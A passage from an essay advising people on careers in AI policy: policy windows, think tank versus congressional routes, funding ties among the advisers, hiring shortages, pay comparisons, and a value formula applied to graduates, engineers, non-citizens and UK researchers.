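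In February 2026, 80,000 Hours put the point more bluntly in *Many AI policy careers won't matter*. The argument, which is weaker than the title, is that policy tends to change during short windows when an issue gets attention, so a job matters most if its holder already has the knowledge and contacts when a window opens. The post doesn't count how many careers mattered, so "many" is a judgment, though a reasonable one. In the earlier guide's example of a short window, Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The average federal hire takes more than twice as long, so someone who waits for a crisis before applying will probably miss the window.

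The formula treats all years as equal, so it doesn't account for policy windows. One year in which Congress is writing an AI law may be worth more than the other four years. The value of think tank work is especially uneven. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, said that if people judged think tanks by whether governments adopted their policies, "most would probably fail most of the time."

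Todd Moss, a former State Department official who runs a think tank on energy poverty, agrees that the failure rate is huge. In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government* (2026), he says most of his policy work consists of private one- or two-page memos, each written to get a particular person to do a particular thing. He advises candidates to ask interviewers what they were trying to achieve with a recent op-ed, and to listen for a real answer. This approach is probably effective, but it is awkward for junior researchers, because if their best work is private, they leave with good contacts but not much to show the next employer.

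Advisers disagree about how early to specialize. 80,000 Hours tells beginners to put general policy experience ahead of specialization and warns that most entry-level jobs won't focus on AI. TechCongress (2025) tells engineers to pick one policy area and learn it well. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who now leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, also favors specializing early. He argues in Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* (2026) that AI changes too fast for anyone to stay an expert for long, so a newcomer can quickly become the best-informed person on a neglected question. Both sides may be right about different employers, since a congressional office wants someone who can cover subjects as different as AI, farm bills and veterans' benefits, while a think tank gets more from a specialist.

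### Who pays the advisers

80,000 Hours shares its main funder, Coefficient Giving, with GovAI. It recommends Horizon's fellowship and the career site Emerging Tech Policy Careers, which Horizon publishes, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $2.9 million in seed funding for Horizon from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

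A reader who takes advice from three of these organizations is therefore not getting three independent opinions. Some of the advice does cut against the advisers' interests, though. Horizon places people at think tanks, yet it published Moss's remarks about how often think tanks fail. 80,000 Hours prefers Congress to think tanks as training, even though its main funder has spent far more on think tanks. (The same funder has also paid for fellows in Congress.)

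The evidence is thin, which is a bigger worry than the funding. 80,000 Hours based its older profile of think tanks on published sources and interviews with three think tank employees, two of them junior. Its newer guides draw on more conversations, but none tracks the careers of both people who took the advice and people who didn't.

### Are researchers the people these organizations need?

Several surveys of employers suggest that operations staff, who handle hiring, money, events and management, are harder to find than junior researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the evidence, places operations among the hardest jobs to fill, especially head of operations and chief of staff. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, also reports that employers struggle to find good chiefs of staff. One such vacancy can stop an organization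 from growing, so filling it may do more good than adding a researcher.

The shortage seems to be mostly of experienced people. According to the spring 2026 review, many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. *AI safety is maturing* suggests that there may be plenty of motivated juniors but the field lacks people with years of practice in operations, management, communications or policy. Several sources agree that there is a shortage in operations, but the evidence for one in communications is weaker.

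Research has a similar gap between junior and senior people. MATS Research, which shares its three named funders with GovAI, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Interviewees said organizations had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they hired people who needed little supervision. Some interviewees thought a three-month fellowship was too short to tell whether someone could work independently. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also found that employers wanted people who could lead work on their own. BlueDot trains people for these jobs, so it has some interest in finding a shortage.

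Most of these sources cover AI safety organizations in general, including technical ones. A center inside a university or a large contractor can presumably hire an accountant with no background in AI. According to the review, public information on hiring in AI governance is scarce, so the review alone is not a good enough reason to retrain as an event manager. But an experienced manager probably doesn't need to become a researcher first.

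There are few training places for such people. The review counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships for AI governance and policy, which it estimates produce several hundred fellows a year. But fellowships in the wider field mostly select for research skill. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* is an exception. Fellows choose their own project, and past projects include organizing an event, managing policy engagement and planning communications for a new organization.

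### What the jobs pay

A GovAI Research Fellow in London earns £84,000 to £103,500, according to an August 2026 advertisement on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. GovAI's Washington range, $134,500 to $170,000, is far above what Third Way, a center-left think tank in Washington, offered in *Policy Advisor, Technology Policy*. Part of the gap comes from seniority, since GovAI's fellows supervise other researchers. The table also uses the stipend in AI Safety Tracker's *GovAI DC Summer Fellowship 2026* and converts pay for short fellowships to a yearly rate.

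| Post in 2026 | Advertised pay | Yearly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Research Fellow, Washington | $134,500–$170,000 | $134,500–$170,000 | Effective Altruism |
| IAPS senior fellow | $22,000 for three months | $88,000 | Rutgers |
| GovAI Washington summer fellow | $21,000 for three months | $84,000 | AI Safety Tracker |
| Third Way technology policy advisor | $68,000–$77,000 | $68,000–$77,000 | Third Way |
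| IAPS fellow | $15,000 for three months | $60,000 | Rutgers |

The yearly rates make the fellowships look better paid than they are. A GovAI fellow who earns $21,000 in three months and then spends three months looking for work has earned the equivalent of $42,000 a year over those six months.

A newcomer to government with a master's degree often starts at grade GS-9, which paid about $70,000 in Washington in 2025. People with several years of relevant experience can reach GS-13, which started at about $121,000. Entry-level pay in Congress is notoriously low, according to 80,000 Hours, unless a fellowship such as Horizon or TechCongress covers the salary. Longterm Wiki lists Horizon's stipend as $113,000, and the base salary for the 2027 cohort is higher, so a fellow in a congressional office probably earns much more than a beginner the office hires directly.

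AI companies generally pay their policy staff more than any of these employers, often partly in shares. 80,000 Hours thinks governance research at a company may offer real influence over how it handles risk, but warns that the work may also help the company build more capable systems. The pay also makes it harder to leave, because a policy manager used to a company salary may find that neither GovAI nor the State Department can match it.

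### A US graduate without policy experience

A junior researcher who books travel and formats footnotes produces less than half the value of a policy official, so v is probably closer to 0.2 for a graduate. But the formula values all government years at 1, even though a junior congressional aide who answers the phones doesn't produce much either.

Suppose instead that the first two years in government are worth 0.3 each for someone who starts at the bottom. With a five-year horizon, v = 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, the value of the direct route falls from 1.2 to 0.78. The think tank route then needs a q of only 0.46 if her time there lets her skip those junior years, but 0.68 if she would still have to start at the bottom. So she should find out what the think tank's former assistants did next, and at what level.

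She will probably do best to apply to congressional offices and think tanks at the same time, and take the first job that gives her real policy work. State governments are also worth trying, since 80,000 Hours considers their jobs less competitive than federal ones and says that new staff often get responsibility earlier. A low-level job at a federal agency is harder to recommend because agencies promote people slowly.

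Applying to both think tanks and government takes extra preparation because they often want different writing samples. Jarom Gordon of Horizon says in *Launchpad* that a think tank often expects a policy brief or blog post, while a congressional office would rather see a good letter to a constituent than a ten-page research paper. A policy memo is useful nearly everywhere, and an applicant can write one without waiting to be hired.

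### A mid-career engineer

An engineer with ten years' experience has technical expertise that government lacks, so her p may be higher. At p = 0.5, with five years and v = 0.5, a think tank is the better choice only if q is above 0.73. That favors applying directly, or through a fellowship with a government placement. Horizon has not required policy experience, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*.

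Interviews by MATS Research support this. Employers said that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs don't know how government institutions work and can't learn it from reading alone. Barnes found that one to three years of policy experience is plenty. A year or two in a Senate office could therefore make a candidate more attractive to think tanks later, the reverse of the usual order. Only a few of MATS's interviews were about governance, but the employers' view fits what think tanks already look for in senior hires.

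Chilson warns that engineers tend to treat laws like code that will run as written. When he tells newcomers that a state attorney general might read their definition of AI differently, they ask why the official wouldn't use the meaning everyone knows. He answers that the attorney general has different motives. An engineer could learn this at a think tank, but she would learn it faster in government, by watching officials argue over a draft.

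The move won't be easy. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years' experience, who called entering the field their most complicated career change. If she isn't ready to resign, she could test the work part-time. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy think tank, runs a five-month program that pays $5,000, according to FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*. Admission is competitive, though. FAS's *Emerging Technology* page reports 3,700 applicants for its 2026 AI safety fellows.

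### A non-citizen in Washington

For a foreign researcher who can't yet take most federal jobs, p is close to zero, and so is c until she becomes a citizen, so any decent think tank offer beats a direct application to the US government. The formula then reduces to q × v × (T − u), which means the job has to be worth doing for its own sake. With a five-year horizon, an offer is worth 2.25 at v = 0.5 and 0.9 at v = 0.2. She should care more than an American would about whether she can choose her topics and publish under her own name, and less about the employer's record of sending people to Congress.

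Her real alternative may be a government job at home. Suppose her chance of getting one is 0.3 after a year, and a year in that government is worth as much as one in Washington. A think tank at v = 0.5 then needs a q of 0.53 to match it. If her own government has only half as much influence over AI, the think tank needs a q of 0.27. 80,000 Hours expects the United States to be the most consequential regulator of AI, which favors staying in Washington. But Barnes reports that employers struggle to find European citizens who know AI, so a German analyst at CSET may have far fewer peers in Berlin than in Washington.

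A green card would open some congressional jobs to her, but 80,000 Hours notes that these are even harder for non-citizens to get. If citizenship is six years away and she thinks the next five years matter most, she should plan as if she will never work for the US government.

### A UK researcher

A researcher already working at GovAI in London can apply to the civil service while she keeps her job, and decide whether to leave only if she gets an offer. Moving would probably mean a pay cut, since most British policy officials earn well below GovAI's £84,000 minimum.

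Much of the American advice doesn't apply to her. British civil servants stay when the government changes, and ministers bring in only a small number of political advisers, so no election will open thousands of jobs to think tank staff. Moss says the United States is unusual in letting people in their twenties reach very influential posts. If he is right about Britain, where he has not worked as an official, her first years in a department would be worth less than an American's, and staying at GovAI would look better.

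But her think tank job may not last. Oxford University Careers Service's *Think Tanks* cites a 2025 global survey in which the median think tank had 17 employees and 40 percent of organizations were cutting staff because of funding shortages. GovAI is growing, but a researcher at a smaller British institute should include the risk of redundancy in her estimate of v. She should also look at universities and charities, since people in this field often move between them and government.

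If she is unsure, she would learn more from a secondment to DSIT than from any formula. Six months would be long enough to see how the department makes decisions and whether anyone there would want her back. Before she goes, she should get GovAI to agree in writing to keep her job open.
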